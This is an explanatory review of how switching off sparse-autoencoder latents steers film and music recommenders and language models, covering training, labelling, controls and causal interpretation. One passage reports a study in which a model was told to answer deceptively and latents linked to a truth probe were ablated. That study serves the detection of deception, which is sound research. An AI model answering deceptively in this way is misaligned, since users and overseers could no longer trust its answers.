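# Controlling Model Behaviour by Ablating Sparse-Autoencoder Latents: Evidence from Recommenders and Language Models

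## What is a sparse-autoencoder latent, and how is one ablated?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to make the inside of a larger one readable. It rewrites the numbers at one of the larger model's layers as a sum of a few units, called latents, drawn from a pool of thousands or even millions. Many latents have a meaning that a person can recognise. One may be active on science-fiction films, another on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Ablating a latent means switching it off while the model runs. If the latent's label is right about how the model works, ablating it should remove science fiction from a list of recommended films, or the bridge from a paragraph. Researchers have tested whether it does, and what else it changes, in recommenders and language models.

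A recommender uses data about a user, usually a history of films watched or products bought, to score each item in a catalogue, and it shows the user the highest-scoring items. A language model takes a stretch of text and scores every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The recommenders in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues, 2025) read a user's history in order and predict the next item, much as a language model predicts the next token, and they use the same transformer architecture. Other recommenders ignore order and compare a vector for the user with a vector for each item. *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies SAEs to both kinds.

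### Why single neurons are hard to read

A model turns its input into scores through a series of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers called an activation. A language model has one activation per token at each layer, and a sequential recommender has one per item in the user's history. The vector has 64 entries in the recommenders of Klenitskiy and colleagues, and thousands in large language models.

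Reading an activation one entry, or neuron, at a time often fails because the inputs that make a given neuron large have nothing in common. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a summary of the AI company's early SAE work, describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives part of the explanation. If a layer has *n* neurons and reacts to far more than *n* features of its input, the average neuron must respond to more than one. This crowding is usually called superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied in very small networks. The hypothesis is that a model stores each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and fits in more concepts than there are dimensions by using directions that are almost at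 right angles to one another.

An SAE is meant to recover those directions. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* (2023) decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) stressed that the method needs only unlabelled activations and uses far less computing power than training the model itself.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

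An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into one activation value $z_i$ for each latent:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix of weights, $b$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are constant offsets, and ReLU sets every negative number to zero, so no latent ever takes a negative value by itself. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

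$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, which the latent adds to the activation when it is active. The reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, is the part of $x$ that the sum does not reproduce.

There are usually many more latents than dimensions, so without some further pressure the SAE could reproduce $x$ in endless uninformative ways. Training therefore has to force most latents to zero. The older method adds an L1 penalty, the sum of the activation values times a weight $\lambda$:

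$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

Training could reduce the penalty in this formula without changing the reconstruction, by halving every $z_i$ and doubling the length of every $d_i$. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, prevented this by multiplying each activation value in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. *Llama Scope* (2024), which trained SAEs on an open language model from Meta, instead reset every decoder direction to length one after each training step.

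The L1 penalty can also make ablation incomplete. Because the penalty grows with activation values, it pushes the values of active latents below what the best reconstruction needs. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured this by freezing the decoder and the set of active latents, then searching for the values that gave the best reconstruction. In L1-trained SAEs, those values were on average higher than the encoder's. An ablation that subtracts too small a value leaves part of the concept in place.

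Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, preferred a second method, TopK. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is only the squared reconstruction error. The researcher chooses $k$ directly, and the shrinkage disappears. Wang and colleagues use a TopK SAE that expands a 64-number user vector into 1,024 latents and lets 8 of them be active at once. Later variants let the number of active latents vary between inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, lists BatchTopK, which fixes the total number of active latents for a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU, which learns a threshold below which a latent counts as off.

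Some latents never become useful under either method. Roughly 65% of the approximately 34 million latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE were "dead", meaning they were never active over a sample of ten million tokens. Gao and colleagues reduced the share to 7% in a 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4, partly by adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reproduce the SAE's remaining reconstruction error.

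Making an SAE sparser makes it less accurate, and Klenitskiy and colleagues measured this trade-off in a film recommender. They trained SAEs with different L1 weights, replaced the layer's real output with each SAE's reconstruction, and recomputed the recommender's nDCG over the top ten items, which is higher when the item a user actually chose ranks nearer the top.

| L1 weight | Variance explained | Latents active on average | nDCG@10 |
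|---|---|---|---|
| no SAE | – | – | 0.100 |
| 0.05 | 1.000 | 137.3 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.958 | 102.1 | 0.098 |
| 0.2 | 0.850 | 29.0 | 0.095 |
| 0.3 | 0.676 | 9.3 | 0.087 |
| 0.5 | 0.060 | 0.6 | 0.041 |

They chose 0.1, which also gave the best match between latents and film genres. About 100 of the 2,048 latents are active at a time, which is sparse relative to the total but still more than the 64 numbers in the activation they represent.

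### Where labels come from

Training yields numbered latents without names. The simplest way to name a latent is to look at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Templeton and colleagues show the top 20 texts for each latent, and for one latent nearly all of them refer to the Golden Gate Bridge. Texts that activate it less strongly fit the label less well and include references to other bridges and monuments. To check such labels, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about a thousand activating passages per latent from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Passages with strong activations matched the labels well.

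Latents are easier to name in recommenders because the items in a catalogue already have attributes such as genre. Klenitskiy and colleagues correlate latents' activation values with genres and take the best-matching latent for each genre. The correlation is 0.71 for horror, 0.64 for science fiction and 0.29 for crime. The mean over 19 genres is 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best single neurons of the original layer. Neither the recommender nor the SAE had seen genre labels in training. *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (2025) also reports latents found without supervision, for popularity and trends over time as well as genre. This method can only name concepts that the attributes cover, so Klenitskiy and colleagues had to inspect latents by hand to find one for the *Star Wars* series and one for films of the 1980s.

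Millions of latents are too many to inspect by hand, so language models now write most of the labels. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open pipeline for this. It collects passages on which a latent is active, prompts a language model for a description, and then scores the description on other passages. In one form of scoring, a model uses only the description to predict whether a new sentence will activate the latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that describing and scoring 540 latents cost about 50 dollars, 45 of which went on the scoring.

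Wang and colleagues adapted the idea to recommenders. For each latent, they took the ten cases with the highest activation values and had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write a one-sentence description from five of them. They then tested the description on the other five and on five cases where the latent was inactive. For one sequential recommender on Amazon grocery data, this produced 1,004 distinct descriptions, of which 157 were at least 80% accurate on the test cases. Human experts rated descriptions above that threshold 3.89 out of 4 for relevance. The descriptions that passed are therefore believable, but most did not pass, and ten cases per latent is a small test.

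A label can score well even when it is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label covering every "stop" still scored highly. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) argue in *Semantic Regexes* that free-text labels are vague and inconsistent, and they propose a structured language for writing them.

A deeper limitation is that every method so far describes the inputs that activate a latent, not the latent's effect on the output. Templeton and colleagues state that a latent could respond reliably to something and have no function. One of the scoring methods of Paulo and colleagues does judge a description against the effects of changing the latent, and they found that it explains latents the other scores miss. Using a label to predict behaviour therefore requires changing the latent and observing the effect.

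### The edits

The procedure is much the same in every experiment. Run the model up to the SAE's layer and read the activation $x$. Encode it to get the activation values. Choose a new value $c$ for latent $i$, write the altered activation back, and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the reconstruction error stays in place, the altered activation is

$$x' = x + (c - z_i)\, d_i$$

The common edits differ mainly in the choice of $c$.

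- **Zero ablation** sets $c = 0$, which subtracts the latent's whole contribution. Plain "ablation" nearly always means this.
- **Mean ablation** sets $c$ to the latent's average value over some reference data. The reason for it is that zero may be an unusual value for a latent that is active most of the time. For a latent that is zero on almost every input the mean is close to zero too, and the two edits nearly coincide.
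- **Clamping** sets $c$ to any number the researcher likes, including values above anything seen in the data and negative values, which the encoder can never produce.
- **Adding a decoder direction** skips the encoder and computes $x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$ for some multiple $\alpha$. The latent's existing value stays in place underneath the addition, whereas clamping overwrites it.

As a toy example, suppose activations have two numbers and the SAE has two latents, with decoder directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, both of length one, and no offset. On some input, the latents have values 2 and 1, so the reconstruction is $2 \times (1, 0) + 1 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)$. The true activation is $(2.7, 0.9)$, so the error is $(0.1, 0.1)$. The table shows the results of editing the second latent, first with the error kept and then with it dropped, assuming the latent's mean value is 0.25.

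| Edit to the second latent | Error kept | Error dropped | Change due to the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.7, 0.9) | (2.6, 0.8) | (0, 0) |
| Zero ablation | (2.1, 0.1) | (2.0, 0) | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| Mean ablation | (2.25, 0.3) | (2.15, 0.2) | (−0.45, −0.6) |
| Clamp to 3 | (3.9, 2.5) | (3.8, 2.4) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Clamp to −1 | (1.5, −0.7) | (1.4, −0.8) | (−1.2, −1.6) |

Adding twice the decoder direction has the same effect as clamping to 3 on this input, because the latent started at 1. If it had started at 0, the same addition would bring it only to 2. Ablating the second latent also lowers the first coordinate, because the two directions overlap. Such overlap is one source of side effects in real models.

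Zero ablation is practical because it has no strength to tune, as *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) notes. It also does nothing on inputs where the latent is already at zero, which makes it a gentle edit and sometimes a weak one. In the film recommender, the latent that best matches science fiction is active on 87% of science fiction items, but the one that best matches drama is active on only 37% of drama items, so ablating it cannot affect most dramas. Clamping reaches every input, but someone must choose its strength.

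Clamp values are hard to compare between papers. Klenitskiy and colleagues set the activation directly to whole numbers from −10 to 10, and 5 already exceeds most values in their data. Templeton and colleagues use multiples of the highest value that the latent reached on the SAE's training data, typically between −10 and 10, so their scale is much larger. They also apply the clamp at every token, whereas Klenitskiy and colleagues, in their main evaluation, apply it only at the last item of the history.

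### Keeping or dropping the reconstruction error

The two middle columns of the table correspond to two methods used in practice. Templeton and colleagues split the activation into reconstruction and error, change one latent in the reconstruction, and add the error back unchanged. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) gets the same result by subtracting the chosen latents' contributions directly from the original activation. Klenitskiy and colleagues instead replace the layer's output with the edited reconstruction, which discards the error.

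Dropping the error changes the activation in addition to ablating the latent. In the toy case, the ablated $(2.0, 0)$ differs from the original $(2.7, 0.9)$ by $(-0.7, -0.9)$, but the latent accounts for only $(-0.6, -0.8)$ of that. The remaining $(-0.1, -0.1)$ comes from replacing the activation with an imperfect copy, and would be there even if no latent had changed. The fair comparison is with the unedited reconstruction, $(2.6, 0.8)$, because the two runs then differ only in whether the latent is present. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) use this baseline for that reason in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, and *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same baseline for an image classifier.

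How much this matters depends on the SAE. In the film recommender, the reconstruction alone lowers nDCG from 0.100 to 0.098, so any loss of accuracy from an edit should be measured from 0.098. With an L1 weight of 0.3, the reconstruction would have lowered nDCG to 0.087, and comparing an edited model with the original 0.100 would wrongly attribute that 13% drop to the latent. The gap can be far bigger in large language models. When Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions of their 16-million-latent SAE, its language-modelling loss rose to that of a model with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. A change of that size could easily hide the effect of one latent.

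Keeping the error is the better default for controlling the original model, because without an edit the model runs exactly as before. However, the error can contain part of the concept that the edit should remove. The toy error $(0.1, 0.1)$ has a component of 0.14 along the second decoder direction, and zero ablation leaves it there. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that keeping the error does not guarantee that the edited activation resembles those that occur in normal use. The reconstruction baseline is a fair comparison, but it measures a latent's effect in the reconstructed model. Because later layers are not linear, subtracting the same amount from the original model's slightly different activation may have a different effect.

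### What predictable control requires

A single striking example shows that an edit can work, but Lamsiyah and colleagues class a few selected successes as weak evidence of control. For strong evidence, they require suitable baselines, robustness and a measurement of side effects. Predictable control through a labelled latent has four requirements.

The ablation has to produce the intended change. If a latent is labelled "science fiction", ablating it should lower the share of science fiction in the recommendations. The drop should be larger than in a matched control, where the same edit is applied to comparable latents.

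The effect has to grow with the size of the change to the latent, so that an operator can stop at the right strength. This can hold only within a range. Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp latents beyond their observed values to get interesting results, but at around 100 times the observed maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

The effect of ablating a latent has to hold across inputs. Ablation may work for some users or prompts and do nothing, or the opposite, for others, and an average can hide this. Hoang and colleagues ablated the same latents in many contexts in Google's Gemma-2-2B and found that few of these ablations shifted the output scores in a consistent direction.

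The ablation must also leave most other behaviour unchanged. In a recommender, other genres must keep roughly their old share, the lists must still suit the individual user, and nDCG must stay close to its baseline. In a language model, the text must remain fluent and the model must keep abilities unrelated to the label.

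## When does an ablation show that a latent causes what its label says?

A label describes only the inputs that activate a latent, so it records a correlation. That correlation can appear whether later layers use the latent's direction to compute the output or ignore it and use another direction that rises and falls with it.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a minimal example of the second arrangement. Suppose an activation has two entries that are equal on every input, $(x, x)$, and the output depends only on the second. The first entry then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect. More data of the same kind would not reveal this, because the two entries would still be equal. More generally, the paper proves that if an edit moves activations in a direction along which they never vary on natural inputs,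 observation cannot determine the size or sign of the edit's effect without further assumptions about the model.

Guo and colleagues also show the problem in a real model, Google's Gemma-2-9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. They ranked latents by how strongly their activity correlated with the probability of the right answer. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed that probability, but ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter of the size. The 23rd latent had therefore been suppressing the right answer. They picked this example after seeing their results, but it agrees with their wider finding that, across four models, a regression on latents' activity predicted the right sign for an ablation's effect in only 17–35% of cases. The regression failed partly because it used only the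 last token, and many of the latents were active only at earlier ones.

An ablation changes the latent while the input stays fixed, so any difference between runs with and without the ablation is an effect of the edit. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, this supports a claim about the edit, but explaining what the unedited model does requires further evidence.

### Necessity, sufficiency and selectivity

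A latent is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it removes the behaviour. It is sufficient if activating it (steering) produces the behaviour on inputs where it would not otherwise occur. An edit is selective if it leaves other behaviour unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that ablation suggests necessity only on the inputs tested, and steering suggests sufficiency only in the context tested.

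A latent can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Suppose two latents each have the value 1, and a behaviour appears whenever their sum is at least 1. Each latent is sufficient because it can produce the behaviour alone, but neither is necessary because ablating one leaves the other in place. If the behaviour needs a sum of 2, each latent is necessary and neither is sufficient. An operator therefore needs evidence from ablation to remove science fiction from a list, and evidence from activation to add it.

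Selectivity matters because a damaged model loses many behaviours at once. If an ablation scrambles the whole ranking, science fiction may well become rarer in the top ten. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures selectivity in a toy network whose true features are known. It divides the drop in the target output by the average amount the other outputs moved. A ratio near 1 means that the ablation lowered the target output by about as much as it moved the others on average.

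Ablating a latent may have a strong effect that differs from the one its label describes. *Decodability is Not Causality* tested latents that contribute to a "truth" probe, a linear classifier trained to read truth from a model's activations. The model was told to answer deceptively while judging factual statements True or False. The ablation removed 16 latents to which both the probe and the model's own output were sensitive, and it changed 90 of 800 answers, 86 from True to False and 4 from False to True. Accuracy did not rise from its baseline of 40%. The latents clearly affect the answer, but they push the model towards the word "True", so ablating them would not make it honest.

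A null result is harder to interpret. If ablating a latent changes nothing, this shows little more than that the model could do without that latent on those inputs. The latent may have been inactive. Other latents may carry the same information, as in the toy case with a threshold of 1, or later layers may compensate. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas of AI assistants, adds that a model can recover the same information from other tokens. In its preliminary check, ablating a single latent rarely changed the behaviour already known to be tied to it, so the study steered latents up and down instead. Ablating all the latents suspected of carrying the information, at every token, is a fairer test of whether the model depends on it.

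### Controls

The most useful control is to ablate other latents. *Decodability is Not Causality* compared three sets of equal size. Ablating latents that both the probe and the model relied on flipped 13% of answers with 16 latents and 27% with 54. Ablating latents that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and ablating random latents flipped 1%. The random sets are a weak control, though, because most of the SAE's 16,384 latents are inactive on any one prompt, and ablating an inactive latent does nothing. Indeed, the random ablations left the model's next-token probabilities almost unchanged. Control latents should be active about as often and as strongly as the latents being tested.

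A second control adds random noise, or a random direction, of the same length as the edit. It tests whether any change of that size would have had the same effect. This is usually a weaker test than a comparison with matched latents, because a random direction in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to any particular direction that later layers use. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) lists several precedents for this control.

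When researchers test thousands of latents and keep the one with the largest effect, that effect will be partly luck, so they should measure it again on held-out inputs. Guo and colleagues therefore chose latents on 7,063 prompts and measured their effects on another 1,755. *Decodability is Not Causality* repeated its test by ranking latents on one half of the data and ablating them on the other. Ablating the shared latents flipped 12.2% of answers, and ablating the probe-only latents flipped 8.5%. The shared latents still had the larger effect, but the gap was narrower than in five repeated runs without that split, where the figures were 10.5% and 5.9%.

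Experimenters also need to fix their prediction before the edit, so that they cannot choose a measure afterwards. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, committed six predictions per model to version control before computing any held-out result. Each prediction had a numerical pass mark, and the paper reported the misses along with the passes. For a labelled latent, such a prediction would specify which behaviour should decrease, the smallest decrease that counts, and which behaviours should not change.

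### Nine latents and a word-matching task

Hoang and colleagues ran one of the clearest matched-control experiments, on Gemma-2-2B. In their Word Content task, the model has to learn randomly chosen rules from examples in the prompt. For instance, lists containing "produce" and "smell" go with the answer "find", and lists containing "names" and "drop" go with "our". The prompt ends with a new list, such as "agreed age miscellaneous reduced might meantime force smell produce", and the model should answer "find". They tested only prompts that the unedited model answered correctly, so accuracy starts at 100%.

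Hoang and colleagues chose latents by their activity at the final token, just before the answer. To qualify, a latent had to be active on 90% or more of the examples overall. It also had to reach that rate within individual rule sets, for no fewer than 900 of the 1,000 sets. The second condition excludes latents tied to particular words. Nine of the roughly 65,000 latents in a TopK SAE qualified. The researchers set all nine to zero at the final token and kept the reconstruction error. For comparison, they ablated 20 sets of nine other latents with similar activation frequency and average strength.

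Ablating the nine chosen latents reduced accuracy to 18.4%, while ablating the matched sets reduced it to 93.6% on average (standard deviation 4.0 points). The test was repeated on three more tasks and with other SAEs.

| Task | TopK: latents ablated | Accuracy, chosen / matched | ReLU: latents ablated | Accuracy, chosen / matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word Content | 9 | 18.4% / 93.6% | 25 | 76.5% / 93.4% |
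| Copying what followed an earlier phrase | 5 | 65.1% / 95.7% | 5 | 95.7% / 98.3% |
| Applying rules about invented words | 22 | 47.1% / 95.7% | 78 | 71.3% / 94.4% |
| Translating a word | 14 | 72.9% / 98.2% | 27 | 89.9% / 98.7% |

A third type of SAE gave results close to TopK's on three of the tasks, but a much larger drop, to 17.9%, on the rules about invented words. Ablating the chosen latents did more damage than ablating the matched ones in all 12 combinations. The match cannot be exact, because the selection rule took every latent that passed both thresholds, so each control falls short on at least one. This mismatch is unlikely to explain a 75-point gap, but it could matter for the 2.6-point gap in the ReLU copying test.

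The result is good evidence that the nine latents, as a group, are necessary for this task on these prompts. Hoang and colleagues note that it does not show that each of the nine is necessary. Nor does an ablation show that activating the latents would produce the skill where it is missing. The ablation also seems unlikely to affect only this task, since the reported overlap between the TopK sets implies that four of the five copying latents are among the nine, and ablating them probably impairs copying too. Because the latents were chosen by their activity across prompts, not by a readable label, the experiment shows that the group matters but not what each latent should be called.

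### Latents for ungrammatical sentences

Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, made selectivity part of their test. They hypothesised that language models contain latents that detect broken grammar and make ungrammatical sentences less probable. They used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one word, with one sentence grammatical and the other not. The pairs cover 13 phenomena, such as subject–verb agreement. At each layer tested, they ablated the latents whose activations increased most from the grammatical to the ungrammatical sentences, and compared the result with that of ablating a random set of the same size.

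They required ablation to raise the probability of ungrammatical sentences by more than the random control did, to leave the probability of grammatical sentences almost unchanged, and to have a stronger effect on the ungrammatical sentences, all at once. The table shows how many of the 13 phenomena met each condition with statistical significance in at least one layer.

| Condition | GPT-2 | Gemma-3 270M | Gemma-3 1B | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 9B |
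|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical sentences more probable | 9 | 13 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Grammatical sentences stable | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Stronger effect on ungrammatical | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| All three in the same layer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first hypothesis held widely, and the other two mostly failed. For example, in the GPT-2 test of subject–verb agreement, ablation raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.263, while the random control lowered it by 0.021. But ablation also raised the log-probability of grammatical sentences by 0.229, almost as much. The latents seem to affect how probable sentences are in general, so the first increase alone doesn't show that they represent "bad agreement". Ablating only the top latent did not solve this problem.

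The third condition deserves less weight than the second. Its formula compares the probabilities of the two sentences after ablation, but its wording calls for comparing how much each probability changed. Sentences about "island effects" (limits on where a question word can come from) therefore passed it in GPT-2, even though ablation had lowered the probability of the ungrammatical ones more. The difference between the two changes, calculated from Hardy and Padó's figures for GPT-2, shows a larger shift in favour of ungrammatical sentences than under the control in 12 of 13 phenomena, though some of these differences are tiny and may be noise. The latents therefore do seem somewhat specific to grammatical violations.

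The evidence that stability fails is stronger. In the same GPT-2 figures, which use one layer per phenomenon, none of the 13 phenomena met the stability condition. For ten, the change exceeded the permitted 0.05. The other three stayed below that limit and failed only the comparison with the control. Switching these latents off would therefore affect ordinary sentences as well.

### Edits that work by an unused route

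Even a selective ablation with good controls leaves doubt about whether the latent normally causes the behaviour. The edit can create an activation that the model never produces by itself, and later layers may respond through a route that plays no part in normal use. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) raised this objection to subspace patching, a related method. In its simplest form, the experimenter runs the model on one input but sets the activation's component along a chosen direction to its value from another input.

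Their toy network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden units $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The output is always $x$, and it comes entirely from the third unit, because the second is always zero and the first isn't used. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in the value from a run on 5, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden units change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for an input of 5. Judged by its effect on the output, the patch succeeds perfectly, but it does so by activating the second unit, which is zero on every natural input, and leaves the third unchanged.

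Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence that introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". They trained a direction inside one layer so that patching it would swap the names, and the patch reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the next weights map to zero, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference. They also patched a direction in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. This reduced the preference by 140.7%, reversing it, and the reduction was still 127.5% after a comparable removal. They recommended working in the residual stream and checking the mechanism as well as the output.

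Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed the method under attack, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their best argument uses the same toy network. Everyone agrees that the third unit is the genuine carrier, but it fails the removal test too. When the part of its direction that the output ignores is removed, the patch from 5 moves the output only from 1 to 1.8. They also pointed out that the suspect patch in GPT-2 changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts.

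The reply shows that the removal test alone cannot separate genuine directions from spurious ones. The underlying problem remains, because the toy patch still depends on a value that the second unit never takes. On the 4.2%, Makelov and colleagues had already argued that one component often supplies only part of a signal, so a large shift in preference can matter even if the answer stays the same. Someone who only wants to change the output may accept an unusual route if it is reliable, but that is not enough to conclude that the model normally uses the latent as labelled.

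SAE ablation is less exposed to this objection than a trained patch. SAE training fits decoder directions to reconstruct activations and does not reward them for changing the output, and zero ablation subtracts only what the latent was contributing on that input. Many SAEs, including those of Hoang and colleagues, also sit in the residual stream. Some risk remains because removing one latent can leave a combination of the others that never occurs naturally. Clamping a latent far above its usual range is riskier. As a partial remedy, Lamsiyah and colleagues list replacing the latent's value with one it takes on another real input.

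Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, measured how far several methods shift activations from their natural distribution, and found a shift even in SAE reconstructions. Some of this shift is harmless because it doesn't affect what later layers compute. But in a small constructed network, they showed that an edit could produce the intended answer through a unit that is inactive on all natural inputs, then produce a third, unintended answer when the context changed. Testing the edit only in the first context would have missed this. They recommend reporting how far an edit moves activations from their natural range, and repeating the edit across many contexts.

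## Do recommendations change as a latent's label predicts?

Recommenders allow an unusually direct test of a latent's label. Films in a catalogue already have genres, so an experimenter can edit a "science fiction" latent and count the science-fiction films in each user's recommendations before and after. Klenitskiy and colleagues did this over a wide range of edit strengths and also measured how much the edits reduced accuracy.

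### Five genres at 21 doses

Klenitskiy and colleagues trained small transformer recommenders on two public datasets, MovieLens-20M (film ratings) and Music4All (listening histories). For films they used two three-layer models. GPTRec reads a history from first item to last, and BERT4Rec reads it in both directions. They trained the recommender on 60% of the training users and collected activations for the SAE from the other 40%. The SAE has 2,048 latents and reconstructs the first layer's output. The results below are for GPTRec on films unless noted.

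They picked five genres: Action, Children, Fantasy, Sci-Fi and Western. For each genre, they took the latent that correlated best with it and clamped it to every whole number from −10 to 10 at the last item of each user's history. They then counted the genres in the top-ten lists. Averaged over users, the share of the latent's own genre rose steadily with the clamped value, from close to zero at large negative values to very high at large positive ones. The music recommender behaved the same way.

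One user's recommendations illustrate the effect of raising a latent. Before the edit, they were mostly Action and Thriller films. Setting the Sci-Fi latent to 2 added several science-fiction films and kept some of the original titles. At 5, all ten films were science fiction, but Action and Thriller remained among the most common genres, so the list still reflected the user's taste.

The sweep has no matched control, but the five latents partly serve as controls for one another because they all received the same doses. Raising the Western latent increased only Westerns, while raising the Children latent reduced Drama, Thriller and Crime. A general disturbance of the model would have affected the same genres each time. The averages don't show how many individual users followed the trend.

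### Why ablation left some films in place

Another user's original list consisted of science-fiction films. Setting the Sci-Fi latent to 0 removed only some of them, but setting it to −2 removed them all. The list's other genres, Action, Adventure and Thriller, remained.

If the latent has the value $z$, ablation subtracts $z$ units of its decoder direction, while clamping it to −2 subtracts $z + 2$. Suppose the latent has the value 1 and adds 1 point to the scores of science-fiction films, the rest of the activation adds another point, and the effects are additive. Ablation then leaves 1 point. Clamping the latent to −1 leaves none, because it also cancels the point from the rest of the activation.

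The rest could come from several sources. Other latents also respond to science fiction, including one for the *Star Wars* series and others for single episodes. In the main sweep, the edit applies only to the last item of the history, so the two later layers can still read unedited activations for all the earlier films. The latent may also have been at zero already, for instance because the last film was a comedy, in which case ablating it changes nothing. The reconstruction error is not a possible source, because Klenitskiy and colleagues discard it.

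Ablating the latent (setting it to 0) indicates that it contributed to this user's science-fiction recommendations but was not necessary for all of them. Clamping it to −2 indicates that an operator can suppress the genre by pushing against the latent's direction. That may be enough for someone who just wants fewer science-fiction films, but it is weak evidence of what the latent was doing before the edit, because the later layers never received a negative value in training. The ablation is therefore the better test of whether the model recommended those films because of this latent.

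Lowering several latents together, like setting one latent to a negative value, can affect what a single ablation misses. *Steering dense music retrieval with open-vocabulary concept discovery* (2026) takes a group of 5, 10 or 20 latents for a musical tag, subtracts a weighted amount from each, and sets any negative result to zero. This keeps each latent within the range that an encoder can produce, although the combination of values may still never occur naturally.

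### More active latents than dimensions

Ablation has another problem in this recommender. About 102 latents are active at once, but each activation has only 64 numbers, so the same activation can be written as a sum of latents in more than one way.

The effect of ablating a latent depends on how the encoder divides an activation among latents. For example, an autoencoder for two-dimensional activations might have three latents with decoder directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, the last labelled "Sci-Fi". The activation $(0.6, 0.8)$ can be written as one unit of the Sci-Fi latent, or as 0.6 units of the first latent plus 0.8 units of the second, with the Sci-Fi latent at zero. Ablating the Sci-Fi latent removes the whole activation in the first case and nothing in the second. The L1 penalty favours the first description, because its latent values sum to 1 instead of 1.4, but the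 encoder computes these values in one pass and only approximates the best choice.

With 102 active latents and 64 dimensions, there are at least 38 independent ways to adjust the latents' values together without changing the vector they add up to. How much science fiction an ablation removes therefore depends partly on the description this particular SAE happened to learn. This is less of a problem for large clamps. At a dose of 10, the effect depends mainly on the latent's direction, and it makes little difference whether the latent started at 0.5 or 1.

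Klenitskiy and colleagues noticed that the average match between latents and genres varied between training runs, and they averaged five runs per setting when choosing the SAE's size and penalty. A stronger penalty would have avoided the surplus but somewhat reduced accuracy.

### Related genres and a wrong label

Changing how often one genre was recommended also changed how often others were. The Fantasy latent also brought in more Adventure films. In the music recommender, raising the rap latent increased hip-hop, raising the metal latent increased rock, and the share of pop tended to fall in both cases.

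Some of these shifts are unavoidable because most films belong to several genres. The genre frequencies that Klenitskiy and colleagues report add up to 2.9 genres per film watched, so a list with more Fantasy in it will usually contain more Adventure, however selective the latent is. The other shifts come from the latents themselves. Children and Animation share a best latent, as do Thriller and Mystery, so an operator has no separate control for each genre. An operator could have predicted most of these shifts from the correlations between latents and genres, but not from the label "Fantasy" alone.

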